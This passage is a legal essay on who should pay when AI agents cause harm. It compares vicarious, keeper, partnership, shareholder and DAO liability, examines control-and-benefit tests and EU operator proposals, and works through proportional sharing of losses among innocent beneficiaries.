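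Some critics doubt that vicarious liability has a coherent policy to go back to. The Quarterly Medical Law Review's *The Supreme Court Examine Vicarious Liability for Rape* (2023) quotes the judge Lord Pearce's 1965 remark that the doctrine had grown from "social convenience and rough justice", and considers it still apt because the result in *BXB* was harsh on a vulnerable claimant. Oxford Law Blogs (2023) reads *BXB* as confirming the idea that whoever stands to benefit should carry the burden, but also lists rival explanations for the doctrine, including compensating victims and spreading losses.

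An older English case poses a problem for the argument that employers should pay for harm their employees do because they benefit from the work. In 1949 a lorry driver named Martin Lister reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurers paid the father, then sued the son in the company's name to recover the money. In 1957 the House of Lords allowed this by three votes to two. If the company should pay because it benefits, it is hard to see why it may pass the whole cost on to a driver. British insurers were evidently uncomfortable with this too, since they agreed among themselves not to bring such claims in ordinary cases.

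The law professor Jason Neyers offered another explanation in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability* (2005). He argued that an employer implicitly promises to protect employees from losses they incur by doing its work, and that the victim can in effect rely on that promise. His theory would explain why the bank owed nothing for its doctor, since people who run their own businesses normally carry their own risks. But most employees have probably never heard of such a promise, and the law that allowed the claim against Lister seems incompatible with one.

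The benefit rationale is more convincing as a reason to make an employer pay rather than an employee. A driver on an hourly wage shouldn't have to bear all the risks of a delivery business whose profits go to somebody else. The rationale is less useful for deciding who should pay among everyone who gains from the business. The company's customers get their parcels and its landlord gets his rent, but nobody expects them to compensate a cyclist the driver injures.

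Vicarious liability also requires somebody to have committed a legal wrong. The driver owed the cyclist a duty to take care, and his employer is liable because he broke it. An AI agent owes no such duty in law. So if the florist replaces her assistant with an agent that cancels the same order, the rival shop loses its claim to $1,500 unless it can find another person at fault. For this reason, Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, proposes treating what a company's algorithms do as acts of the company.

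### Whose car is it?

Vehicles raise a similar problem, because the person who benefits from a journey may not be driving. English law makes an owner liable if somebody else drives the car with the owner's consent and for the owner's purposes. In a 1953 case, a car owner had asked a friend to drive his car from Birkenhead to Monte Carlo, where they planned to use it on holiday. The friend had a collision on the way, and the court held the owner liable because the journey was partly for his benefit.

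The House of Lords refused to take this much further. In *Morgans v Launchbury* (1972), a man went drinking in his wife's car and then asked a friend to drive. The friend crashed, and the injured passengers sued the wife. She had let her husband use the car and presumably benefited from having it in the family, but she was not liable because neither man was driving on her behalf. The judges thought Parliament should decide whether to make car owners generally liable, since insurers would need to adjust.

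Japan's legislature had already gone further with a 1955 statute, which requires someone who puts a car into operation "for their own benefit" to compensate anyone it kills or injures. They can escape liability only by proving that they and the driver took proper care, that the victim or some third person was at fault, and that the car had no defect. Few defendants can prove all three, so the rule is close to strict liability.

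Japanese courts decide who counts as an operator by asking who had *operational control* of the car and who received the *operational benefit*. Usually the same party has both, such as a company whose employee drives its van or a thief who drives a stolen car. In 1973 the Supreme Court of Japan considered a taxi company that had left a car unlocked in its yard with the key in the ignition. A stranger stole the car and crashed it. The court held that the company was not liable as an operator, because by then it had neither control nor benefit.

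A person can also meet the test of control without meeting the test of benefit. A 20-year-old man who lived with his father and depended on him financially bought a car, which they registered in the father's name. After the son had an accident, the court held in 1975 that the father was an operator. It emphasised that he was in a position to supervise how the car was used, and said little about how he benefited. Japanese scholars have debated ever since whether the test of benefit still adds much to the test of control.

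Germany has a similar rule, although its statute doesn't mention benefit. The *keeper* of a vehicle is liable without fault if its operation kills or injures someone or damages property. The courts define the keeper as the person who has the use of the vehicle, pays its running costs and has the power to decide how it is used. Someone who leases a car for several years is therefore normally its keeper. The leasing company normally isn't, even though it owns the car and profits from the lease, because it doesn't decide how the car is used.

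These rules can apply without a human driver. When Germany changed its traffic law in 2017 to allow automated driving, it left the keeper liable and doubled the maximum payable if the automated system causes the harm. A Japanese government study group recommended in 2018 that operators remain liable for automated cars, and that insurers who compensate the victims be able to recover money from manufacturers. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car can therefore claim compensation without first finding out why the software failed.

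If lawmakers extended a keeper's liability to AI agents, the florist would be the obvious keeper. She runs the agent on her own account, pays its subscription, and decides what it may do. The company that rents it to her is like a leasing company, except that it can often change how the agent behaves after she has started using it. It may therefore make sense to treat both the florist and the rental company as keepers, but the hotel would not be one. The new rule would also have to cover purely financial losses, such as a cancelled contract. The Japanese statute covers only death and injury, and the German one adds only property damage.

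The law does not always impose stricter liability on those who profit from an activity. Under German law, someone who keeps a dog as a pet is liable without fault if it bites a visitor, but a farmer who keeps a dog to guard the farm can escape liability by showing that he supervised it with proper care. The legislature wanted to protect people who needed animals to make a living.

### Sharing the profits of a business

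For most of the period between 1793 and 1860, English courts came much closer to treating benefit as enough to make someone liable. The rule is usually traced to *Waugh v Carver* (1793). Two firms of shipping agents on the south coast of England agreed to share parts of each other's commissions but said expressly that neither would be responsible for the other's losses. One of the agents ran up debts, and his creditor sued the other firm. The court accepted that the firms had not meant to become partners, but it still made the other firm pay because that firm had taken a share of the profits.

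The judges reasoned that a business pays its creditors out of its profits, so whoever takes a share of the profits takes some of the money the creditors rely on. This argument has obvious weaknesses. A business also uses its income to pay wages and rent, but nobody thought a shop's landlord should be liable for all its debts. And a creditor who had never heard of the person sharing the profits can hardly have relied on that person's wealth when he decided to lend.

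The House of Lords abandoned the rule in *Cox v Hickman* (1860). An iron business could not pay its debts, so it handed its works to trustees, who were to run the business and divide the profits among its existing creditors until they were repaid. Hickman later supplied the works with iron ore and was not paid. He sued two of those creditors, arguing that they were partners because they shared the profits.

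The judges disagreed. Lord Cranworth said that someone is liable for a business's debts because other people are running it as his agents. Sharing the profits often suggests that they are, but doesn't prove it. The old creditors were just waiting for their money. Under Britain's Partnership Act of 1890, receiving a share of the profits is still evidence that someone is a partner but does not by itself make them one.

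Suppose the florist borrows money to pay for her agent's subscription and promises the lender a tenth of her profits. Under the rule in *Waugh v Carver*, the lender might have to pay the rival shop the full $1,500. Since *Cox v Hickman*, he would normally owe nothing, unless he took part in running the shop or the florist was running it partly on his behalf.

### Shareholders who risk only their shares

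Shareholders have a stronger claim than the florist's lender that a business is run for them, since they own it. But by 1860 Parliament had let most companies give shareholders *limited liability*, which means that they can lose what they paid for their shares but don't have to pay the company's debts. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares in a company that sells AI agents may make $50,000 from them. If the agents cause more harm than the company can pay for, she loses no more than her shares are worth, and the victims bear the rest.

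Limited liability lets people invest in companies they know little about without risking their homes or worrying about how rich the other shareholders are. Banks that lend to a company can protect themselves by charging more interest or asking for security. But the rival shop never agreed to give the florist credit and had no chance to bargain.

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that shareholders should remain protected from a company's contractual debts but should pay for the harm it wrongfully does to strangers when the company can't pay. Each would pay in proportion to the shares they held. Suppose a company owes its victims $30 million and has only $10 million. Its shareholders would owe the other $20 million, and someone who held one ten-thousandth of the shares would owe $2,000. She would owe no more than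 that even if another shareholder went bankrupt.

The main reason they gave was that shareholders who keep all the profits from a dangerous business, but bear only part of the losses, have reason to want it to take too many risks. Small shareholders can't supervise a company, but Hansmann and Kraakman thought they wouldn't need to. If a company seemed likely to cause a disaster, investors would pay less for its shares, which would give managers a reason to be more careful.

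Under this proposal, a stake in the profits would be enough to make someone liable, even without any control. It would also reach people who had never made a profit. A woman who bought her shares just before the company's troubles came to light might owe $2,000 without having received a dividend. Hansmann and Kraakman suggested setting the date when shareholders become liable early enough to stop people from selling their shares once managers could see the claims coming.

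The law professor Joseph Grundfest replied in 1992 that the shares of dangerous companies would end up with investors whom courts could not easily reach, such as foreign funds with few assets in the country. Janet Cooper Alexander argued the same year that American state courts would often lack power over shareholders who lived elsewhere. Both objections are serious, and more so now that investors can move money abroad in seconds. But California made shareholders pay a proportionate share of their companies' debts until 1931, and large companies still did business there. The economist Mark Weinstein later found little sign that share prices rose when the state ended the rule.

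### Token holders without a company

Some investors never formed a company that could protect them from their organisation's debts. A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, is a group whose members usually vote on decisions with cryptocurrency tokens, while software carries out much of its business. Anybody can buy tokens on an exchange, often without giving a name. In two Californian cases, people who had lost money argued that the token holders were ordinary partners, which would make each liable for everything the organisation owed.

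The first case began in November 2021, when a developer for the bZx DAO, which ran a service for lending and trading cryptocurrency, opened a document in a phishing email. The document contained malicious software, which a hacker used to get the developer's passwords and take about $55 million from the service's users. The DAO adopted a plan to repay them, but some users calculated that it would take thousands of years. Nineteen users, who had lost $1.7 million in total, sued the founders and several investors for negligence.

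In California, people who carry on a business for profit together as co-owners can become partners without meaning to. State law also presumes that someone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Southern District of California found it plausible that everyone who held a token was a partner, since token holders could propose and vote on decisions, including a decision to pay themselves from the DAO's treasury.

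The defendants called this a radical expansion of partnership law. The judge was unsympathetic, because the founders could have formed a company with limited liability and chose not to. One of them, Kyle Kistner, had said publicly that they were handing control to the community so that they would be unable to comply if regulators asked them to. The judge dismissed the claim against the company that operated the trading service when the theft happened, because the users had not alleged that it held tokens, shared profits or helped manage the DAO. Yet, rather oddly, someone with $50 of tokens who had never voted could in theory be liable for $55 million.

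The US District Court for the Northern District of California made a more careful distinction in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency, invests it for them, and keeps 5% of the earnings. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's tokens and sold them at a loss. He sued Lido and four investment firms that he said were its partners, arguing that Lido should have registered the tokens with the SEC.

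Judge Vince Chhabria let the claims against three of the firms go ahead. Paradigm had reportedly guided how Lido developed. Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million of tokens and announced that it would take part in governance. Dragonfly had bought $25 million of tokens, then used them to vote for Lido to sell Dragonfly more. The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels alleged only that it had bought tokens and that one of its founders had praised Lido, not that it had taken part in running Lido.

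Control distinguished Robot Ventures from the other three firms, since all four stood to profit if Lido did well. Lido had not yet distributed any profits to token holders, but this didn't help the other three, because under Californian law sharing profits is only evidence of a partnership. The firms argued that partners must each have ultimate control of the business, but the judge held that a right to take part in managing it with others was enough. That requirement is fairly easy to meet, and it is close to the position the House of Lords reached in *Cox v Hickman*.

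Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* warns that token holders who take part in governance may be personally liable for what a DAO does. That gives them a reason not to vote. In 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission treated people who had voted with their bZx tokens as members of an association that had broken the law. Summer Mersinger, one of its commissioners, objected that the agency was punishing and discouraging participation in governance. A careful token holder who votes for better security could become liable, while a careless one who never votes collects the same gains and owes nothing.

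Treating every holder as a partner would remove that incentive but create a worse problem. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* points out that people who bought tokens later could take on unlimited liability for what the organisation had already done. Hansmann and Kraakman's proportionate rule would be much fairer to them. Under it, someone with a millionth of the tokens in the bZx case would owe at most $55.

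Both judges were deciding only whether the claims could proceed, so they had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and neither ordered anyone to pay. Judge Chhabria expressly left open whether Lido's partnership included only the founders or everyone who held a token. In *Houghton v. Leshner* (2023), which concerned another DAO, a judge in the same district also let claims against alleged partners continue and left the limits of their liability for later.

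State legislatures have given DAOs ways to protect their members from liability. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* notes that Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming had already passed laws limiting liability for DAOs by the time of the bZx decision. In 2024 Wyoming created a type of non-profit association for DAOs, and in 2025 token holders in Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange, voted to set one up. Its members are generally not liable for its debts merely because they are members. A victim can claim from the association's treasury, but if the treasury is empty, she is in much the same position as the victim of any other insolvent business.

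AI agents could make these cases harder. A company arguing on Lido's side in court said that Lido was just autonomous software, which nobody could sue. Judge Chhabria rejected this because Lido allegedly had a treasury, held votes and employed more than 70 people. Suppose instead that an AI agent runs a trading business by itself, with no employees or votes, and automatically sends the profits to its token holders. If it harms a stranger, the holders could argue that, like Robot Ventures, they had managed nothing. But as far as the judge knew, Robot Ventures had only bought tokens. These holders would be receiving profits, and California presumes that someone who shares a business's profits is a partner. They would have to persuade a court that they had never carried on the business together and that the agent was not carrying it on for them.

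## Should benefiting from an AI agent be a test of liability for it?

The token holders of an AI agent that trades by itself don't control it, so they would be liable for the harm it causes only if the law treated their profits as sufficient grounds. Diamantis considered such a rule for companies and concluded that it would make the wrong people pay, but he kept benefit as half of the test he proposed.

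Vicarious liability doesn't help someone harmed by an algorithm if every employee behaved properly, so Diamantis asks when the algorithm's act should count as the company's own. His term "algorithm" covers robots and AI agents. He takes two familiar reasons for making employers pay, control and benefit, and tries each as a separate test.

### Control alone

To decide whether a company has control, Diamantis asks whether it designed the algorithm and whether it can modify it, override its decisions or switch it off. The power to make another firm do these things also counts, such as a large customer's power to insist on a repair. No single power is decisive, and several companies may each have enough of them to have control. The threat of liability gives those companies a reason to pay for testing and monitoring that they would rather do without.

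The florist can switch her agent off and change its instructions, but she can't retrain the model behind it. The company that rents it to her may be able to do all three. Under this test, the cancellation of the rival shop's order could be an act of both businesses, whatever either earned from it. It could not be an act of the hotel, which had no power over the agent.

Diamantis thinks the test is too broad. Suppose a company built a social media platform, can alter it or shut it down, and supervises it responsibly, but a user still steals somebody's identity through it. He thinks automatically treating the theft as the company's act would be unfair and would prevent nothing, since the company is already as careful as we want it to be. He also worries that it would discourage companies from developing useful software.

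The example may show only that he has defined control too loosely. The company controls the platform but not the thief. If liability depended on who could have prevented this particular theft at a reasonable cost, the company would not be liable, and nobody would need to look at its profits.

### Benefit alone

The case for a benefit test rests on fairness. When a court orders a company to pay, the burden falls on people such as shareholders, whose savings shrink, employees, whose jobs become less secure, and lenders, who run a greater risk. Hardly any of them could have prevented the harm. Diamantis thinks the best reason for making them bear the burden is that they also share in the company's gains. He admits that this reason works better for shareholders than for employees, because the employees who get big bonuses in good years probably also have the safest jobs in bad ones.

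On this test, if a company claims substantial benefits from an algorithm, any injury the algorithm causes is the company's act. Diamantis objects that this would cover people who use a search engine. Estimates of what Google earned from each user ranged from $10.09 to $359, while some economists estimated that the average user valued internet search at about $17,500. Even on the highest estimate of Google's earnings, the user gets about 98% of the combined value. If the search engine illegally used somebody's personal data, a test based only on benefit would seem to make its users liable. Diamantis had no figures for businesses that use Google, but a hotel that uses it to find florists presumably also gains more than Google earns from the hotel.

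Diamantis adds that it would make little sense to hold the users liable and let Google's owner, Alphabet, off. But the test would cover Alphabet too, because it earns a little from each of a vast number of users, and its total benefit is substantial by any standard. It would still be absurd to make all the users defendants.

The example is less damaging to the beneficiary pays principle, which concerns only what someone gained from a particular wrong, because the example includes everything people gain from a search engine, even when it harms nobody. A person who looked up a soup recipe gained nothing from the misuse of a stranger's data, so she would owe nothing. Someone who used the search engine to find a pirated textbook might have saved $80, and would owe at most that. The example is a good reason not to make everyone who benefits from a system liable for all the harm it does, but it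 doesn't rule out a much smaller duty to give up what one gained from a particular wrong.

People who search the web every day are a harder case for the benefit-and-burden principle, because they do gain from a risky activity. Keating could answer that they should contribute only indirectly, by paying slightly more for the service or seeing a few more advertisements. That seems right, but it makes the company the one to sue, and benefit alone doesn't explain why.

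### Requiring both

Diamantis concludes that an algorithm's act should count as a company's act only if the company both controls the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. In *Who Pays for AI Injury?*, Diamantis explains that liability would be unfair if the company never set out to benefit, and unproductive if it had too little control to fix the algorithm.

He applies the test to two deaths. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Arizona. The person whose job was to monitor the car seems to have been looking down at the time. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family. On the combined test, hitting her was Uber's act, because Uber stood to gain from its self-driving cars, had designed and monitored them, and could modify or override them or take them off the road.

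The other case is less clear. In 2015 a robot at a Michigan car-parts plant entered an area it was not supposed to enter and killed Wanda Holbrook, a worker there. Her employer, Ventra Ionia, benefited from the robot's work. But it doesn't seem to have designed the robot, and Diamantis could not establish from public information whether it could have modified or stopped it. If it could not, the killing was not Ventra Ionia's act, and Holbrook's husband would have to sue whichever company had designed the robot or could update it. He did sue five robotics companies, one of which had won its part of the case by the time the article came out. If no company had such powers, Diamantis thinks the husband could sue Ventra Ionia in the ordinary way, because one of its employees must have authorised using a robot without essential safeguards.

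Both companies clearly benefited, so both results depend only on control. Benefit matters only in the example of the social media platform, where Diamantis measures it differently. He says the platform company fails the benefit half of the test as long as it isn't profiting from the illegal use. Yet it certainly profits from the platform, just as Uber hoped to profit from its cars. Uber would escape liability too if only gains from the harmful event counted, because it gained nothing from Herzberg's death. But if gains from the algorithm in general count, the platform company meets the benefit half of the test.

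Diamantis could avoid this difficulty by saying that the identity theft was the user's act, not the algorithm's. That seems right, but then he would no longer need to ask who benefited.

A company that meets both conditions may still not have to pay, because the test settles only whose act it was. The victim normally also has to show that the company was at fault. Diamantis insists on fault because he thinks strict liability would hold back innovation. Suppose the florist's shop is a company that chose a good agent and told it to leave other people's orders alone. The cancellation would count as the shop's act, but the rival shop might still get none of its $1,500. In earlier work, Diamantis suggested that courts could infer a company's state of mind from patterns in the harm it does, including harm done through algorithms. A florist whose agent cancelled other people's orders every week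 would then be more likely to be found at fault than one whose agent did it once.

Litigants could also argue about how much control or benefit is "substantial". Diamantis accepts that this would make lawsuits expensive and hard to predict, but he prefers it to a fixed threshold because companies would divide up their powers and profits to stay just below the line. His worry seems realistic, since the founders of the bZx DAO said they were giving up control so that they could not comply with regulators. But it also applies to his own test, because a founder who really gives up control and keeps a large share of the tokens would no longer meet both conditions.

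### Treating the agent as an employee

*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) uses the same two conditions more ambitiously. It proposes that a company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The company would then be liable for any harm the algorithm does, just as if a human employee had done it. Diamantis thinks some companies are already automating work partly to reduce their legal risk, and this rule would give them less reason to do so.

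The florist who replaced her assistant with an agent would then be in the same legal position as when she employed the assistant. She would probably owe the rival shop $1,500, since an assistant who cancelled a competitor's order after being told to leave it alone would plainly have done wrong. Other cases would be harder, because someone has to decide what counts as a wrong by software. A court could ask what a careful human assistant would have done with the same instructions and information. That comparison works for cancelling an order, but less well for work no human could do, such as responding to 10,000 price changes a second.

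In *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, a student post for New York University's *Journal of Law & Business*, Brady criticises the comparison between AI agents and employees. American courts generally hold an employer liable for an employee's act when the employee meant, at least partly, to benefit the employer, but software doesn't mean to benefit anyone. Brady also argues that a human employee can depart from what the company wanted, whereas an AI system's conduct is inseparable from the company's own design.

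The point about intention is correct, though Diamantis avoids it by asking whether the company benefits rather than what the algorithm intended. The point about design fits a bank that builds a closed system for its own use, but not the florist, who rented an agent that somebody else designed and that did the opposite of what she asked. Brady would treat AI as a structural part of the firm, which is close to what Diamantis proposed in 2021.

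In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) said that any model of this kind should lead to good outcomes, stand a realistic chance of adoption and encourage companies to build algorithms that people can explain. He found that most available models failed.

### The European Parliament's operator

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) also uses both benefit and control. It contains a draft law, which the Parliament adopted in October 2020 and sent to the European Commission, that would have made the *operators* of AI systems liable for injuries, damage to property and some other losses. A *frontend operator* is anyone who "exercises a degree of control over a risk" connected with the system and "benefits from its operation". The definition of a *backend operator* doesn't mention benefit, and covers anyone who continuously defines the system's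 features and provides its data and essential support.

The European Parliament justified operators' liability entirely by their control, comparing an operator to the owner of a car. Under the draft, someone who merely uses a system would have been liable only if she was also an operator. A passenger in a driverless taxi would therefore not have had to pay a pedestrian it hit, even though the taxi was on the road for the passenger's benefit.

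Control would also have determined how operators shared the cost. Suppose a florist delivers bouquets with a robot. Another company, which did not make the robot, steers it remotely and updates its software. The robot injures a cyclist, who is entitled to €30,000. If the robot was on the draft's list of high-risk systems, both businesses would be strictly liable, and the cyclist could claim the whole sum from either. The businesses would divide it according to how much control each had over the risk. If the steering company had 80% of the control, it would end up paying €24,000 and the florist €6,000, even if the florist made ten times as much money from the deliveries. If the steering company went bankrupt, the florist would have to pay the full €30,000.

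The benefit condition is probably meant to exclude people who control a system for someone else. A shop assistant who sends the robot out each morning has some control over the risk, but the deliveries are the florist's business, and it would be harsh to hold the assistant liable for them.

Under the draft, operators of AI systems not on the list could have escaped liability by proving that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed its updates. But if an outsider had interfered with the system and could not be traced or could not pay, the operator would still have had to compensate the victim. In much the same situation, Butt would make whoever gained from the interference pay, whereas the European Parliament chose the operator. Parliament's choice is easier to apply, because an operator can buy insurance in advance and a victim can usually identify the operator.

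The Commission never took up the draft. Instead it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew, and changes to the Product Liability Directive.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, revived the idea of an operator. Bertolini proposes strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. The operator would be whoever controls the system and benefits economically from its use. When several firms have contributed to a system, working out which of them caused the harm is slow and expensive, so the operator would pay first. It could then recover money from the others and pass on the remaining cost through insurance and higher prices. Bertolini also wants one rule for the whole European Union, so that member states do not each write their own.

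Bertolini suggests, though, that lawmakers could replace this definition with one that refers to a system's provider and deployer, to match the EU's AI Act. In the Act, a provider is roughly whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, and a deployer is whoever uses it professionally. Neither definition mentions benefit. An earlier study for the European Parliament (2020) likewise recommended strict liability for the party best able to control and manage the risk. If benefit can be dropped from the definition so easily, it can't be of much use in identifying the right defendant.

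Benefit still plays a part in the reasons for the rule. Bertolini says one purpose of liability is to make the businesses that benefit from the spread of AI bear the costs that come with it. This applies the benefit-and-burden principle to businesses that also have some control.

### Beneficiaries who control nothing

A limited search found nobody who applies the beneficiary pays principle to AI by name, and no proposal from 2025 or 2026 that would make people pay for an AI system's harm merely because they had gained from it. Such work may exist, but it doesn't seem to have influenced the debate much.

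Part of the explanation may be that compensation in general has received too little attention. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that researchers have made much more progress on preventing AI harm than on working out who should compensate for it, especially when the harm crosses national borders.

People who write about liability mostly look for somebody who was at fault. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. To produce it, the system creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang think a claim of vicarious liability for the copying would fail, because the user never asked for it and was in no position to supervise it. For vicarious liability, American copyright law generally requires both a right and ability to supervise the copying and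 a direct financial interest in it, which is another test that combines control and benefit.

To deal with such cases, Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine how the system pursued its goal, what it could predict and what safeguards it had. Courts would use this as evidence about the choices of the people who built and used the system, and divide responsibility among them. The method could help a publisher whose books the agents had copied. But suppose the user passes the report to a friend, who makes $50,000 by acting on it. The friend made none of the choices the court would examine, so the method gives the court no reason to make her pay.

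Duffy's argument that those who profited most from AI should pay is closer to a benefit test. But he meant corporations that profited from AI's development, and they usually have a good deal of control over it.

Another likely reason for the silence is that no bystander gained from the best-known accidents, which killed Elaine Herzberg and Wanda Holbrook. Bystanders more often gain from someone else's loss when agents compete for things in short supply, such as roses, cheap flats and places in a pilates class. If more people send agents to compete for them, lawyers will probably find the question harder to ignore.

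### A reason, a filter or a clue?

The table applies the three tests to people around the florist's agent. It ignores the fact that Diamantis meant his tests only for companies.

| Would this person answer for what the agent does? | Control alone | Benefit alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The florist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company that rents out the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant who types the instructions | Perhaps | No | No |
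| A volunteer who maintains free software that the agent uses | Perhaps | No | No |
| A small shareholder in the rental company | No | Yes | No |
| A customer who regularly gets cheap roses | No | Yes | No |
| The hotel | No | Doubtful, after one lucky purchase | No |

If a test already requires control, also requiring benefit can only narrow who is liable. Here it excludes the assistant and the volunteer. These tests never make someone liable merely for benefiting.

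The benefit requirement gives sensible results for the assistant and the volunteer, but it could also protect people who ought to pay. MJ Rathbun's operator, who called the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh a "social experiment", had plenty of control over it but no known income from it. If only economic benefit counts, as in Bertolini's definition, the operator might not be liable under the rule. A lawmaker could count satisfied curiosity as a benefit, much as English courts accept that a prison benefits from its kitchen work. But then almost everyone who runs an agent would count as benefiting from it, and the requirement would exclude very few people. It would be simpler to leave benefit out of the definition and make an exception for those who act on somebody else's behalf.

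Benefit is more useful as a reason for liability than as a test of it. It helps explain why the florist should pay instead of her assistant, and why making her company pay isn't unfair to its shareholders. But the business also had control in both cases, so neither shows that benefit alone would be enough to justify liability.

Benefit can also be a clue to who controls an agent. English courts since *Cox v Hickman* have treated a share of the profits as evidence that someone is a partner. Similarly, if an anonymous agent earns money, the account that receives it may lead an investigator to the operator. But the clue isn't reliable. Shambaugh thought that whoever created the RATHBUN cryptocurrency was probably an opportunist and not the person running the agent. In the roses case, an investigator who looked for whoever got a bargain might well suspect the hotel first.

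Diamantis concedes that his test would be little use if one day nobody controlled or benefited from an algorithm. The trading agent that pays its token holders is a more likely problem, because many people benefit from it and nobody controls it. He requires control so that liability will encourage somebody to prevent harm. The token holders can't repair the agent, but they could refuse to buy into agents with poor safety records, as Hansmann and Kraakman expected shareholders to do with dangerous companies. They also chose to take a share of whatever the agent earned, which the hotel never did. That seems a fair basis for making each of them pay a proportionate share of the harm, even though none could have stopped it.

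## How much would each beneficiary owe?

If every token holder paid a proportionate share of the harm, the payments would add up to the victim's whole loss, even if the agent had earned very little. Someone like the hotel would owe less, because nobody can have a duty to disgorge more than she gained. Under Butt's two limits, a single beneficiary owes the smaller of her gain and the victim's loss. When several people gain from the same act, they also need a way to divide what they owe.

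### Sharing the bill

Suppose a tour operator books 40 cabins at a resort for a festival weekend. Somebody with a grudge orders an AI agent to cancel the booking and then disappears, and the operator loses $10,000. The resort sells the cabins cheaply to a wedding planner, a choir and a school. Compared with booking elsewhere, the wedding planner saves $6,000, and the choir and the school save $3,000 each. None of them knew about the agent.

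Together the planner, the choir and the school gained $12,000, which is more than the $10,000 the operator lost. The fairest simple rule is that each gives up the same fraction of its gain. That fraction is 10,000/12,000, or five-sixths, so the planner owes $5,000 and the choir and the school owe $2,500 each. Splitting the bill equally would cost each of the three $3,333, which would leave the choir and the school worse off than if nobody had cancelled anything.

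More generally, let *L* be the victim's loss, *g* the net gain a beneficiary still has, and *G* the total of all such gains. The beneficiary owes *g* × *L*/*G* if *G* is larger than *L*, and all of *g* otherwise. The victim bears any shortfall. If the tour operator had lost $20,000, the three would hand over all $12,000 and the operator would still be $8,000 short.

A beneficiary's "net" gain excludes any money it has spent in good faith because of the gain. Courts make the same deduction when they accept a change of position. Suppose the school has already spent $1,000 of its savings on a museum trip it would otherwise have skipped. The three beneficiaries now have $11,000 in gains left between them, so each owes ten-elevenths of its remaining gain. The planner owes about $5,455, the choir $2,727 and the school $1,818.

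The planner would still keep $545 after paying $455 more because of the school's museum trip, and the alternative is to leave the extra cost with the tour operator, who gained nothing. The planner could more reasonably object that the school has had its trip and also keeps $182. We could instead make the school pay the whole $2,000 it has left towards its original $2,500, and ask the others to cover the missing $500 in proportion to their gains. The planner would then owe $5,333 and the choir $2,667. That seems slightly fairer, but it changes the amounts only a little and is harder to apply.

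If the tour operator can't find the planner, the choir and the school each owe their full $3,000, and the operator is $4,000 short. If the planner turns up later, it should pay its $5,000. Of that, $4,000 goes to the operator and $500 each to the choir and the school, which had paid more than their shares.

### Should anyone keep the surplus?

Once the operator has its $10,000, the planner, the choir and the school still have $2,000 between them. Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, think innocent beneficiaries should normally give up everything they gained from a wrong, even if the victim needs less.

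In Goodin and Barry's main example, you learn at the age of 50 that your father bribed an official to get you into Harvard. The applicant who should have had your place became a mechanic, was in and out of jail and had a fairly unhappy life. You can't give back an education, so Goodin and Barry think you should pay in cash what it was worth to you, including the higher income and useful contacts you could not have had without it. On their view, you owe nothing if you hated Harvard and got nothing out of it. They accept that people usually deserve what they achieve by their own efforts, and leave open what to do when nobody can separate those achievements from the benefits of the bribe.

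You might have gained only a little while the other applicant lost a great deal. Goodin and Barry think you have done your duty once you have handed over what you gained, whether your father meant to help you or a stranger meant to hurt the other applicant. The rest of the loss should fall on the wrongdoer or an accomplice, if one can be found. Otherwise the victim might have to bear some of it, for instance if he could have done nearly as well at another good college but never applied. They suggest the public could cover what remains.

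Goodin and Barry reject the proportional rule in a version of the case with ten bribes and one victim. Suppose each student gained $100,000 and the person they kept out lost $100,000. Under the proportional rule, each student would pay $10,000 and keep $90,000. Goodin and Barry would collect the full $1 million, give the victim his $100,000 and find a good use for the other $900,000, such as a fund for years with more victims than beneficiaries. They argue that doing wrong shouldn't become cheaper because others are doing it too, and that an innocent person presumably shouldn't keep more just because others also gained.

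The argument works better for wrongdoers than for beneficiaries. Goodin and Barry point out that if each wrongdoer owed less when there were more of them, they would have a reason to recruit accomplices, but the choir did not recruit anyone. Butt thinks the duty is to repair the effects of the wrong, and nothing is left to repair once the tour operator has its money. His view seems better here, because nobody is then out of pocket if the choir keeps its last $500, and it is hard to see who has a better claim to it.

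In *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing*, Goodin (2013) defends taking gains from innocent beneficiaries on the practical ground that it requires less information than other responses to old wrongs. That advantage matters more when the victims died centuries ago than when an agent's records show whose booking it cancelled. Duus-Otterström calls the view that tainted gains should go back into society's general pool "undirected disgorgement". This view makes most sense when nobody can identify the victim.

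Goodin and Barry are also much less strict about innocent mistakes. If a clerical error had got you into Harvard, they would be more willing to let you keep the benefits and leave the other applicant with his loss. So if a careful owner's agent had cancelled the cabins by accident, their argument for taking the surplus would largely disappear.

A beneficiary may also be unsure whether she gained from a wrong. Goodin and Barry suggest that if there is a 30% chance that your $100,000 came from a bribe, you could pay $30,000, though someone who wanted to err on the side of justice would pay all of it. Under the first approach, a hotel that thought there was a 30% chance that its cheap roses came from a wrongful cancellation would pay $60 of its $200 gain.

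### A place in a class and money in the wrong account

The woman who moved to the front of Andrew's pilates queue can give her place back as long as the class hasn't started. The gym could presumably put the missing name back by hand. Everyone else would move down one, and nobody would have to work out what a place was worth.

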